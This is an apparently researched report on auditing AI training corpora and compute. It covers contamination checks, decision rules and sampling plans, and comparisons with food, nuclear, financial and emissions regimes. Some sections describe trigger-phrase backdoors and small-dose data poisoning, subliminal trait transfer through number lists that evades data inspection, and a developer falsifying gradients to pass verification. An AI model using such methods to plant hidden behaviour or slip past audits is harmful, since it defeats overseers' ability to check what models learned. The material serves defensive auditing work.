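A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in its files, as in BIG-bench, so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Searching for the code takes little compute and raises almost no false alarms, because the code is so unlikely to occur by chance. However, someone may copy the questions to a website without the code, and a developer that wants to train on the test can delete the code and keep the questions. A search for canary strings helps an honest developer find mistakes, but a clean result is weak evidence against a covert adversary.

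Dates can occasionally rule out contamination with less effort. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that could not have trained on their benchmark, which appeared in March 2024, so they chose one whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023. This only works if the end date is correct and the benchmark's questions were not public before the benchmark was released.

### Tests on the model and the grader

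If the auditor cannot search the corpus, tests on the finished model may still show signs of a contaminant. For a known text, the auditor can use membership or dataset inference. For hazardous knowledge, testing what the model can answer may be more useful than counting documents, because the rule usually exists to limit that ability.

Such a test can also raise false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options from their biology benchmark without the questions. Each model chose the correct option at least 50% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in the answers more than knowledge of biology. The researchers removed those 405 questions from their main test.

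Backdoors are harder to find this way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the models with the language-switching backdoor behaved normally without the trigger and even after similar phrases, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would still see nothing unusual. There are far too many possible triggers to try them all, so normal test results are almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

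A grader is much easier to test than a finished model because the auditor can control what it receives. Redwood Research proposes taking random training episodes, changing only the hidden reasoning, and running the grader again. If the score changes more than it does when the auditor regrades the unchanged episode, the reasoning is probably reaching the grader. Software can do this for far more episodes than a person could read. OpenAI found similar errors by automatically scanning its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

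### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The search methods for documents assume that the auditor can recognise a contaminant when looking at it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this is not always possible. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
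2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named the teacher's favourite. In one test, where the favourite was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the student had trained only on numbers.

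*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. This is probably because their weights have the same internal structure, so an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its other preferences toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced most of the effect to a single pattern in the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed this pattern while the teacher wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added it to a teacher without any special instruction, the trait passed to the student.

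Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It occurred with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but only if this set was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The wolf result fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested the same student without the system prompt used in its fine-tuning.

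These findings make it less likely that a trait would pass unnoticed through the pretraining of a large model, but do not rule it out. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 to 7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies.

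Even a complete item-by-item inspection may find nothing. The detection formula uses the share of units that the auditor would recognise as defective, and here that share is zero. Reading all 10,000 lists of numbers would reveal no more than reading ten. Filtering by topic fails for the same reason. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard audits of the input data would not catch the signal.

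The auditor can instead check where the data came from. If a model wrote the data, the record should name that teacher model, its base model, and any instructions or fine-tuning the teacher had received. If the student shares that base model, the auditor should examine the teacher's behaviour as well as the text it wrote. This matters for developers that use one version of their own model to write training data for the next.

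Statistical tests on a whole dataset may also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites methods that look for affected subsets or examine a dataset's average effect on a model's internal activity. Hadley and Gultepe found that the weight changes produced by affected data correlated with the pattern they had used to create the trait. This is promising, but they already knew which pattern to look for.

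An auditor could also fine-tune a trial copy of the student's base model on the dataset and compare its behaviour with the original's. The comparison should cover more than the teacher's known traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a different trait can become stronger in the student than the trait the teacher has. Nief and colleagues' results suggest running this trial with the developer's own fine-tuning method and system prompt, since a student that looks normal under other conditions might still have acquired the trait.

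## Tolerances and compliance rates

Suppose a rule requires a valid licence for nearly all the documents in a training corpus. An auditor samples 3,000 documents at random and finds six without one. The auditor reaches a verdict in five steps:

1. Define the violation.
2. Set the tolerance.
3. Measure.
4. State the uncertainty.
5. Apply a decision rule, which says how the uncertainty affects the verdict.

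The parties can disagree about what counts as a violation. For example, they have to decide whether an unlicensed quotation in a licensed article counts, and whether a licence that expired after the download was valid. If they wait until they have seen the documents, each side can argue for the definition that suits it.

They should also agree on the decision rule before measuring, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories and inspectors, recommends this in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

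### Three tolerances

The word "tolerance" can refer to three different limits:

- The permitted amount is the most that the rule allows, such as 0.3% of documents or 10^26 FLOP.
- The permitted measurement error is how far a measurement may be from the true value. The European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates is of this kind, as is the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from a strengthened ledger audit.
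- The permitted risk is the chance of a wrong verdict that the parties accept, such as a 5% chance of passing a corpus that breaks the rule.

The first and third are mainly policy choices, while tests on honest work can show what measurement error is realistic. A developer that confuses the first two might claim that a limit of 0.3% and a measurement error of 0.1 percentage points allow it 0.4%.

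*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a training run followed its declared procedure. The method handles measurement error separately from the risk of rejecting an honest run. The auditor trains a reference model using the same procedure. Software then compares statistics from the two runs, and the auditor replays a few random segments of the developer's run. The replay tolerance allows for rounding differences, which the auditor measures on the reference run. The researchers set the thresholds for the statistical comparison so that no more than 5% of honest runs should fail. In an evaluation with 2,700 runs, the complete method rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest ones.

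The thresholds also determine how large a violation can pass. In one attack, the developer reverses the sign of some gradient values, which reduces one of the statistics to (1 − 2s)² times its honest value, where s is the severity of the attack. An auditor who accepted anything above half the honest value would miss attacks with s below about 0.15. Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to retrain the model, mostly because of the reference run, so the method is impractical for frontier models.

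A larger sample does not correct a badly chosen error tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) examines AI workflows whose results vary from run to run. A single tolerance, loose enough for the noisiest workflow, caught only 2 of 29 fabricated results. With the same number of repetitions, a tolerance based on how much repeated runs of the same stage differed caught 19 of the 29 and rejected none of 15 honest results. Fifteen results are too few to show that the false-rejection rate is low, because even if the true rate were 18%, all 15 would pass about 5% of the time.

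### Who bears the doubt

Six violations in a sample of 3,000 documents give an estimated violation rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.43%. If the rule permits 0.3%, the estimate is within the limit, but the upper end of the interval exceeds it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes three decision rules that an auditor can apply to such a case.

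Under simple acceptance, the corpus passes if the estimate is within the limit. This allows up to nine violations, so a result of six passes. The developer and the public share the risk of error.

Under guarded acceptance, the corpus passes only if the auditor can be confident that the true share of violations is within the limit. With six violations in the sample, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.39%, so the corpus fails. It would pass with three or fewer. This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because a compliant corpus may fail for lack of evidence.

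Under guarded rejection, the corpus fails only if the auditor can be confident that the true share exceeds the limit, which takes at least 15 violations. A corpus with six violations therefore passes, and the public bears the risk that its true share is over the limit. OIML gives the example of a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% certain that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h should issue tickets only when the gun reads about 107 km/h or more.

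False acceptance means passing a corpus that does not comply, and false rejection means failing one that does. The table shows how often a corpus would pass under each rule.

| True share of violations | Guarded acceptance (up to 3) | Simple acceptance (up to 9) | Guarded rejection (up to 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 15% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 2% | 59% | 96% |
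| 0.4% | 0.2% | 24% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 7% | 47% |

If the true share is 0.4%, simple acceptance wrongly passes the corpus 24% of the time, and guarded rejection does so 77% of the time. If the true share is 0.2%, guarded acceptance wrongly fails the corpus 85% of the time. No choice among the three rules reduces both errors.

The rules also give developers different incentives to cooperate. With a sample of only 1,000 documents, guarded acceptance would allow no violations, while guarded rejection would allow six, or 0.6% of the sample. A developer therefore benefits from good records and a large sample under guarded acceptance, but from poor records and a small sample under guarded rejection. It seems sensible to require guarded acceptance before a developer may advertise that it complies, and guarded rejection before a regulator imposes a fine. A developer with six violations in this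 sample could then not advertise compliance, but would not be fined either.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of goods without inspecting every item. A plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The three rules above correspond to plans with n = 3,000 and c = 3, 9 or 14.

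A plan that allows no violations needs the fewest documents, but it fails honest developers more often. With n = 1,000 and c = 0, a corpus at the 0.3% limit passes with probability 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and a corpus with only 0.1% of violations passes with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The plan with n = 3,000 and c = 3 requires three times as much reading, but it passes the 0.1% corpus 65% of the time and has a lower risk of false acceptance.

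Reducing both risks takes a much larger sample. The auditor would need about 22,000 documents and an acceptance number of 52 to pass a corpus with a 0.2% violation rate 90% of the time and one with a 0.3% rate at most 5% of the time. With a smaller sample, a developer has to keep its violation rate well below the limit to pass reliably.

These calculations assume that the labellers make no mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 0.2% of licensed documents, a corpus with no unlicensed documents would produce six apparent violations on average. If they recognised only three quarters of the unlicensed documents, six findings would put the estimated true share at 0.27%, with an interval extending up to 0.58%. The auditor should therefore correct for labelling errors before applying the plan.

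### Guard bands

For a measured quantity such as compute, the auditor can create a safety margin by setting the acceptance limit below the legal limit. The distance between the two is the guard band:

acceptance limit = legal limit − guard band

Laboratories often base the guard band on the expanded uncertainty U, which is half the width of the 95% interval. Suppose the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, the auditor measures 9.7 × 10^25 and U is 5 × 10^24. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true amount has about a 12% chance of being above the limit. The result passes under simple acceptance but fails with a guard band of U, which lowers the acceptance limit to 9.5 × 10^25.

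ILAC puts the highest risk of false acceptance at 50% without a guard band, 5% with a band of 0.83 U and 2.5% with a band of U. A band of 1.5 U reduces the risk to 0.16%, but more compliant runs fail. These figures apply to a single result at the acceptance limit, and the risk is lower for results further below it.

The auditor can also use four verdicts instead of two. With a guard band of U on both sides of the limit, ILAC's scheme gives:

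| Measured compute in FLOP | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 9.5 × 10^25 | Pass |
| 9.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Conditional pass |
| 10^26 to 1.05 × 10^26 | Conditional fail |
| Above 1.05 × 10^26 | Fail |

The result in the example is a conditional pass, which is more informative than a plain pass or fail, but someone still has to decide what happens next. An international standard for such evaluations, *Statistical methods*, counts sampling error as part of the uncertainty but gives no rule for acting on an inconclusive result. The parties could agree in advance on one further measurement or a second sample of a fixed size. If the auditor could keep extending the sample until the corpus passed, the stated risk of false acceptance would no longer be correct.

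Guard bands work only if U includes all the important errors. OIML assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. Against a covert adversary, U should be the sum of the worst-case errors, as in the compute balance, even though this also widens the band for honest developers.

### Choosing the denominator

A compliance rate can change greatly with the unit in the denominator. Suppose a developer's ledger contains 1,000 jobs that used 20 million chip-hours in total, and one is a forbidden training run that used 12 million. Compliance is 99.9% by job and 40% by chip-hour. If the developer also ran 9,000 tiny permitted jobs, compliance by job would rise to 99.99%, while compliance by chip-hour would hardly change.

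A tolerance of 0.3% is incomplete unless the rule specifies whether it is a share of documents or of tokens. If the six unlicensed documents in the licence example are books of 100,000 tokens each and the other 2,994 are web pages of 1,000 tokens each, the violations make up 0.2% of the documents in the sample but 17% of the tokens.

| Rate per | Suitable for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Run or job | Whether staff follow procedures, such as registering each job | One forbidden run that used most of the compute |
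| Document | Permissions and consent | Long documents, and documents that the developer used many times |
| Token | How much of the training came from a source | Short items that matter, such as test questions |
| Chip-hour | Limits on amounts and shares of compute | Small jobs with serious effects, such as adding poisoned data |
| Developer | How widely an industry follows a rule | The size and seriousness of each violation |

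Auditors also have to decide whether each developer complies before they can calculate a rate per developer. If 19 of 20 developers comply, that rate is 95%, even if the twentieth owns more chips than all the others combined.

Sometimes the useful denominator for a rate is outside the training inputs. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions appear in a corpus of a billion documents, they are a negligible share of the corpus but 10% of the benchmark. The 10% figure is far more relevant to whether people can trust the test scores.

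An average can also conceal a bad part of the whole. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, derives the condition for audits of AI systems in use, and it applies equally to a corpus. The overall rate can be within the tolerance although a subgroup exceeds it, as long as the subgroup's share of the whole is below

(tolerance − rate in the rest) / (rate in the subgroup − rate in the rest)

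If the tolerance is 0.3% and the noncompliance rate is 20% in one source and 0.1% in the rest of the corpus, that source can make up 1% of the corpus without pushing the overall rate above the tolerance. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents would include only about 30 from that source, so the auditor should sample it as a separate stratum.

The auditor has to weight the results from different sources to combine them, and a developer can make the combined result look better by reporting false weights. deVadoss shows that the resulting error is at most the share of weight moved multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest rates. If a developer moved five percentage points of weight from a source with 2% violations to one with none, the estimate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, a third of the tolerance in this example. The weights should therefore come from the committed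 training record, not from a separate summary.

### When a rate is the wrong measure

For illegal images or a forbidden dataset, one confirmed case is a violation regardless of the sample size. A rate could make it look trivial, since one image in 5 billion is 0.00000002%. The auditor should report the number of cases, what the search covered and how often the method misses known examples.

Rates are also a poor guide to single catastrophic breaches. AI Futures Project argues that after-the-fact evaluations do not work when one failure is irreversible and unacceptable. It contrasts AI with US aviation, where the permitted chance of a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight-hour. An airline would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by observation alone. AI developers have far fewer large training runs to observe.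 Even 40 randomly selected runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 7%, so regulators also need evidence about the safeguards that prevent a breach.

When an audit tests many claims, true ones can fail by chance. If a developer makes 20 true claims and each test has an independent 5% risk of false rejection, at least one claim will fail in 64% of audits. The audit statement should therefore give the number of claims tested, including those that passed. Publishing only the claims that passed makes the developer look better than the full results would.

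Repeated audits also increase the risk of false acceptance. A corpus at the 0.3% limit has a 2% chance of passing the strictest of the three plans. If a developer submits 20 such corpora over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 35%. deVadoss compares two ways to control this risk. The first halves the permitted risk at each new audit, starting at 2.5%, so that the total stays within 5%. By the ninth audit, however, even 3,000 documents without a single violation would not be enough to pass. The second, called alpha-investing, restores some of the permitted risk after each pass. This lets good developers keep passing, but it controls roughly the share of passes that are wrong, not the chance of ever passing a corpus wrongly. deVadoss tested both methods only on simulated data.

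Samples that target suspicious material need separate treatment as well. Suppose an auditor examines 200 jobs from a high-risk group and finds 60 violations, then examines 1,000 of the remaining jobs and finds one. Adding the results gives a violation rate of 5.1%. If the high-risk group contains only 2% of all jobs, and the auditor drew at random within both groups, the correct estimate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%

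If the auditor instead picked the 200 jobs by following tips, no weighting can turn the result into a rate for the ledger.

### A minimum set of figures for a compliance statement

The following minimum set is a new synthesis, not a published standard. The example continues the licence audit, with an incomplete sampling frame and some missing documents.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The frame includes 92% of the documents used in training |
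| Sample size | 3,000 documents |
| Selection rule | Simple random sample, drawn after the developer committed to the list |
| Violations | 6 documents without a valid licence |
| Interval | 0.2% of documents in the frame, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.43% |
| Unresolved discrepancies | 12 sampled documents that the developer could not produce |

The auditor should report these figures beside the verdict, along with the definition of a violation, the permitted amount and the decision rule. Readers can then see whether a pass under simple acceptance would have been a fail under guarded acceptance. ILAC similarly requires a statement of conformity to identify the results it covers, the requirements they meet or fail, and the decision rule applied.

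Coverage belongs in the list because the interval applies only to documents in the frame. If the unlicensed rate were exactly 0.2% in the frame and 2% in the missing 8% of documents, the overall rate would be 0.34%, which is above the limit.

The 12 missing documents could affect the verdict more than sampling error does. If all of them were violations, the total would be 18, or 0.6% of the sample, and the corpus would fail under all three decision rules. As with missing workload records, a cautious auditor would count them as violations unless the developer can prove an innocent reason for their absence, and would publish the results with and without the missing documents counted as violations.

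For compute audits, Dean and Larsen also recommend that companies publish an estimated error rate, an analysis of possible mistakes and the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. They also recommend publishing descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by compute. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had categorized those projects correctly, which they cannot do from a percentage alone.

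## What food, nuclear, financial and emissions monitoring can and cannot lend

Inspectors of food, nuclear material, company accounts and carbon emissions have published compliance figures for decades, and proposals for AI audits borrow from all four regimes. Each relies on a property of what it measures, but chips and training data don't always have that property.

| Regime | Unit | Frame | Tolerance | Selection | Cycle |
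|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide residues (US and EU) | A sample from one lot of food | Food on the market or at the border | A legal limit for each pesticide in each food | By risk, and partly at random in the EU | Yearly report |
| Nuclear safeguards | A kilogram or a sealed item of nuclear material | Material that a state has declared | One "significant quantity" | Random items, plus measurements of flows | Checks every month to every year, yearly conclusions |
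| Financial auditing | One dollar or euro in the accounts | The recorded balance | Tolerable misstatement | In proportion to value | Yearly opinion |
| EU Emissions Trading System | A tonne of CO2 or its equivalent | Sites and transport operators that the law covers | A misstatement of 2% or 5% | Every operator, with samples of its data | Yearly verified report |

### A residue has a dose and a method to measure it

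In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits for pesticide residues in food, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests most foods against them. The 2023 figures below come from FDA's *Pesticide Residue Monitoring Program Fiscal Year 2023 Pesticide Report*, and the 2024 figures come from the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) yearly report, *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues, 2026).

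| Programme | How officials choose samples | Samples | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, domestic food | By risk | 1,003 | 2.8% |
| US, imports | By risk | 2,574 | 13.5% |
| EU, coordinated programme | At random, from 12 common foods | 9,842 | 1.2% |
| EU, coordinated and national programmes together | Mostly by risk | 86,449 | 1.8% |
| EU, increased import controls | Suspect products and origins | 39,433 | 3.6% |

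Only the EU's coordinated programme estimates how common violations are on the market, and only for those 12 foods. The FDA describes its own sampling as neither random nor statistically designed. Combining its two groups gives a violation rate of 10.5%, which is high mainly because 72% of the samples were imports. The coordinated programme also tests the same foods every three years, so it can show a trend. The share of samples above a limit rose from 1.4% in 2018 to 2.1% in 2021 and 2.4% in 2024. An AI auditor could repeat a modest random sample of the same kinds of records every year, alongside checks prompted by suspicion.

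In 2024, 234 of the random samples measured above a limit, but only 113 counted as non-compliant once the authorities had allowed for measurement uncertainty. EU laboratories normally assume an uncertainty of 50%, so under guarded rejection a residue has to measure more than twice the limit before the authorities treat it as a violation.

In 23 of the 28 domestic violations and 327 of the 348 import violations, the FDA found a pesticide that had no approved limit for that food, rather than an amount above an approved limit. Any measurable amount of such a pesticide is illegal, and "measurable" normally means at least 0.01 parts per million. A ban on test questions or pirated books in a training corpus is a similar rule, and it would also benefit from a minimum measurable amount. The parties could set this at the smallest amount that a named search method reliably finds, and treat a result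 below it as "not detected" instead of "absent".

Food monitoring works because laboratories can measure a residue with a standard method and toxicologists can relate the dose to harm. Toxicologists start from the dose at which animals show no harmful effect and usually divide it by 100, as Medina Pastor and colleagues explain. Nobody has a comparable figure for training data. Diluting a pesticide makes it less dangerous, but Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to compromise a model however much clean text surrounded them. Inspectors also have no reliable way to detect traits that pass between models through lists of numbers.

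Even food monitoring has gaps. The FDA can test for 781 compounds, including about 78% of the pesticides with current or revoked limits, and acknowledges that it does not know how much people are exposed to the other pesticides. An audit of a corpus should similarly list what its searches could not have found.

The food agencies also act before the yearly report comes out. According to EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food*, officials hold suspect imports at the border until the laboratory results arrive. In the United States, a single bad shipment can be enough for the FDA to detain a firm's later shipments without examining them, and the importer then has to show that each one complies. To end these detentions, a firm generally needs at least five clean shipments in a row and an account of how it fixed the problem. The five shipments are weak statistical evidence, since a firm with violations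 in 13.5% of its shipments would still have a 48% chance of five clean ones in a row, so the FDA has to rely heavily on the firm's account. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer with a confirmed violation to prove compliance before its next large run.

According to the FDA's *Pesticide Residue Monitoring Program Reports and Data*, the 2023 figures were published in December 2025, more than two years after the fiscal year ended. A separate testing programme at the US Department of Agriculture sends results to the regulators every month and notifies them immediately if it finds a residue that could endanger the public.

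### Uranium is conserved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its unit of measurement is the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition of this unit as the approximate amount of material with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235.

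The quantity determines how many items inspectors have to check. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four of them. If β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, N the number of items and d the number of emptied ones, the sample size is about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of drawing at least one empty can, β is 0.1 and n is about 219. The same formula, with 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion and a 95% chance of detection, gives the 180 million draws in the section on contaminants. The formula therefore applies to AI unchanged, but the number of draws it requires is only practical when the smallest harmful amount is a reasonable share of the stock.

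The state could instead take 16 grams from every can, which is 0.8% of the contents and too little for a quick measurement to detect. Inspectors guard against this by testing many items roughly and a few very precisely. An AI auditor likewise needs both many quick checks of ledger entries and a few exact replays, because a developer could slightly understate every entry.

Where plants process material as powder, liquid or gas, there are no cans to count. The IAEA then checks the operator's declared flows and stocks by its own measurements and observation, and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

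MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The compute balance has the same form and some of the same difficulties. After a plant shuts down, operators estimate the material left in pipes and filters, called "hold-up", mainly with models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements. A developer may similarly have to estimate the hours that its chips lost to stalls. Measurement error also grows with the amount of material a plant handles. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if the plant's accounts balanced exactly, they could not rule out a theft large enough for a bomb, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and other evidence.

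A material balance works for uranium because uranium does not appear from nowhere or multiply. Chip time meets this condition fairly well, since a chip is in one place and cannot run two jobs at full speed at once. However, an inspector who suspects a diversion of uranium can weigh the stock again next year, while nobody can measure a chip-hour after it has been used. The auditor therefore needs evidence recorded while the work was running.

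An auditor can use material accounting to measure how much chip time is unexplained, but not to count the copies of a dataset or model. A developer that copies a dataset to an undeclared site still has the original, so a balance of its files would show nothing missing. The same is true of a finished model, which fits on a few drives however many chips it took to train.

The IAEA also sets itself a time limit for detecting a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that this limit should roughly equal the time a state needs to turn the material into weapon components, assuming it has already prepared everything else. The limit is one month for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025), normally three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

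For compute, the comparable figure is the time a fleet of chips would need to perform a forbidden amount of computation. The 100,000 chips in the worked balance would need 2.9 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and a million such chips would need seven hours. If the auditor had a month to detect a violation, the smaller fleet could finish ten runs of that size before the deadline, and the developer could start using each model the day its training ended. Daily or continuous records therefore matter more here than in nuclear inspection, where the material takes weeks to turn into a weapon.

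According to the IAEA, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 190 states in 2024. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

These totals include almost nothing about Iran, the case that mattered most. Iran has refused access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and according to an IAEA report quoted by TRT World, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year. The IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran in January that it could not draw its conclusions without declarations and the access to check them. The EU told the agency's board that the agency had reached no conclusion in 2025 about material previously declared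 at several Iranian facilities.

So a time limit does not secure access. But the agency's refusal to reach a conclusion is worth copying. An AI auditor who loses access should report that it could not verify the claim, rather than let the last favourable verdict stand.

### A ledger entry has a counterparty

Financial auditors decide how much error they can accept in a balance (the tolerable misstatement) before they draw a sample. They normally set it below the amount that would affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many then use monetary-unit sampling, which works like sampling random chip-hours. They select dollars at random and examine the invoice or account that contains each one. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the sample size is about

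n = 3 × recorded amount / tolerable misstatement

Recorded sales of $500 million with a tolerable misstatement of $10 million require 3 × 500 / 10 = 150 selections, or one in every $3.33 million. The factor of 3 is the same as in the basic detection formula, so a ledger of 200 million chip-hours with a tolerable misstatement of 4 million would also need 150 selections, or one in every 1.33 million chip-hours.

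The auditor can also use the method to project errors. If 10,000 of a sampled job's 50,000 chip-hours belong to another category, the entry is 20% wrong. The job represents an interval of 1.33 million chip-hours, so the auditor projects an error of about 270,000 chip-hours.

Sampling by recorded size can miss entries that are understated or left out, which matters more for AI than for sales. Companies usually want to overstate their sales, and an inflated invoice is more likely to enter the sample. A developer that hides training wants its entries to look small. A job of 12 million chip-hours would be certain to enter the sample if the developer recorded it correctly. It would have a 7.5% chance if the developer recorded it as 100,000 chip-hours, and no chance if the developer left it out.

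Financial auditors face the same problem with unpaid bills, which companies prefer to understate. They start with evidence outside the ledger, such as supplier statements or payments made after the end of the year, and check that each debt is in the books. An AI auditor could start with electricity records, network logs or chip deliveries and look for the matching entries in the workload ledger. For compute limits, this is probably the most useful method to borrow from financial auditing, more useful than the sampling formula.

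Financial auditors can check a company's records against those of its counterparties. When a company records a sale, its customer records a purchase, and the auditor can ask the customer directly. Some AI inputs also leave a second record. Chip makers have records of what they delivered, cloud providers of what they rented out, power companies of what they supplied and publishers of what they licensed. But there is no counterparty when a developer trains on its own chips or when one of its models writes text for another, and a website's owner may have kept no record of a crawler's visit. Auditors can therefore use outside records to confirm much about a developer's capacity and purchases, but little about how it used them.

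A counterparty can also lie or be fictitious. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts turned out to be missing. For years, its auditor had accepted confirmations through a trustee. A confirmation is independent evidence only if the auditor chooses whom to ask and receives the answer directly.

Experience and legal duties do not guarantee good audits either. In its 2024 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, found that about 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's signed opinion, down from about 46% the year before. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits may be lower, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these auditors have had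 common standards, trained staff and a regulator for years, and AI auditors have hardly any of this.

### A tonne is a tonne

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies have to hand over one allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit. Few of them measure the gas itself. Most calculate it from the fuel:

emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × share that burns

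A power station that burns 10,000 terajoules of natural gas emits about 561,000 tonnes of CO2, at the standard factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule. The model-based count of training compute similarly uses a factor of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Some power stations instead measure the CO2 in the chimney, much as an auditor might count compute from the chips.

An accredited verifier checks each operator's report, and the operator normally submits it by 31 March of the following year. A misstatement is material if it exceeds 5% of the reported emissions, or 2% for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes. For the power station above, the limit is about 11,200 tonnes. Large sites must also measure their main fuels more precisely, to within 1.5% at the strictest level. An operator that hands over too few allowances pays €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances.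 Verified emissions for 2024 were about 5% lower than the year before.

AI regulators could adopt, with few changes, the sliding scale from emissions monitoring, which requires more accuracy from larger power stations. The European Commission accepts a 30% error in estimates of training compute, whatever the size of the run. It would be just as reasonable to require more accuracy from larger developers, since 30% of a very large run is more compute than most developers ever use.

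Emissions trading works because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a Polish cement works or a Spanish one, but the effect of compute depends on how much of it goes into a single model. If 20 developers each had a permit for 10^25 FLOP and 19 sold theirs to the last one, the total would still be 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But the result could be one model at twice the California and New York threshold instead of 20 models at a tenth of it, which is the outcome a limit on training runs is meant to prevent.

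The capability that a given amount of compute can produce also changes over time. A tonne of CO2 does about the same damage as it did in 2005, and the EU lowers its cap because it wants less damage. From 2024 to 2027, the cap falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below even the European threshold. A regulator that wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to cut the threshold by 67% a year. Otherwise, audits could find perfect compliance even though the rule no longer covered the models it was meant to cover.

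Emissions trading also shows how activity can move beyond what a monitoring scheme covers. If a factory moves its production outside the EU, its emissions no longer appear in the reports, though they still enter the atmosphere. Developers can similarly move training runs out of coverage by using foreign data centres remotely, which is easier than relocating a factory.

### Each large run is a lot of its own

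Food inspectors can use today's shipments of peppers to predict the quality of later ones, because thousands of similar lots arrive every year. A frontier developer may complete only a few large training runs a year, each with new data, code and methods, so a clean audit of one run is limited evidence about the next. Within a single run, however, an auditor can sample from billions of documents, thousands of chips and perhaps a million training steps, and the formulas from the other regimes apply to each of these.

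A random sample cannot show that the run as a whole was harmless. If a food inspector misses one contaminated shipment, its customers may fall ill, but the other shipments are unaffected. A developer serves the same model to all its users, so a single missed defect reaches everyone. Food authorities can also recall a product, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet.

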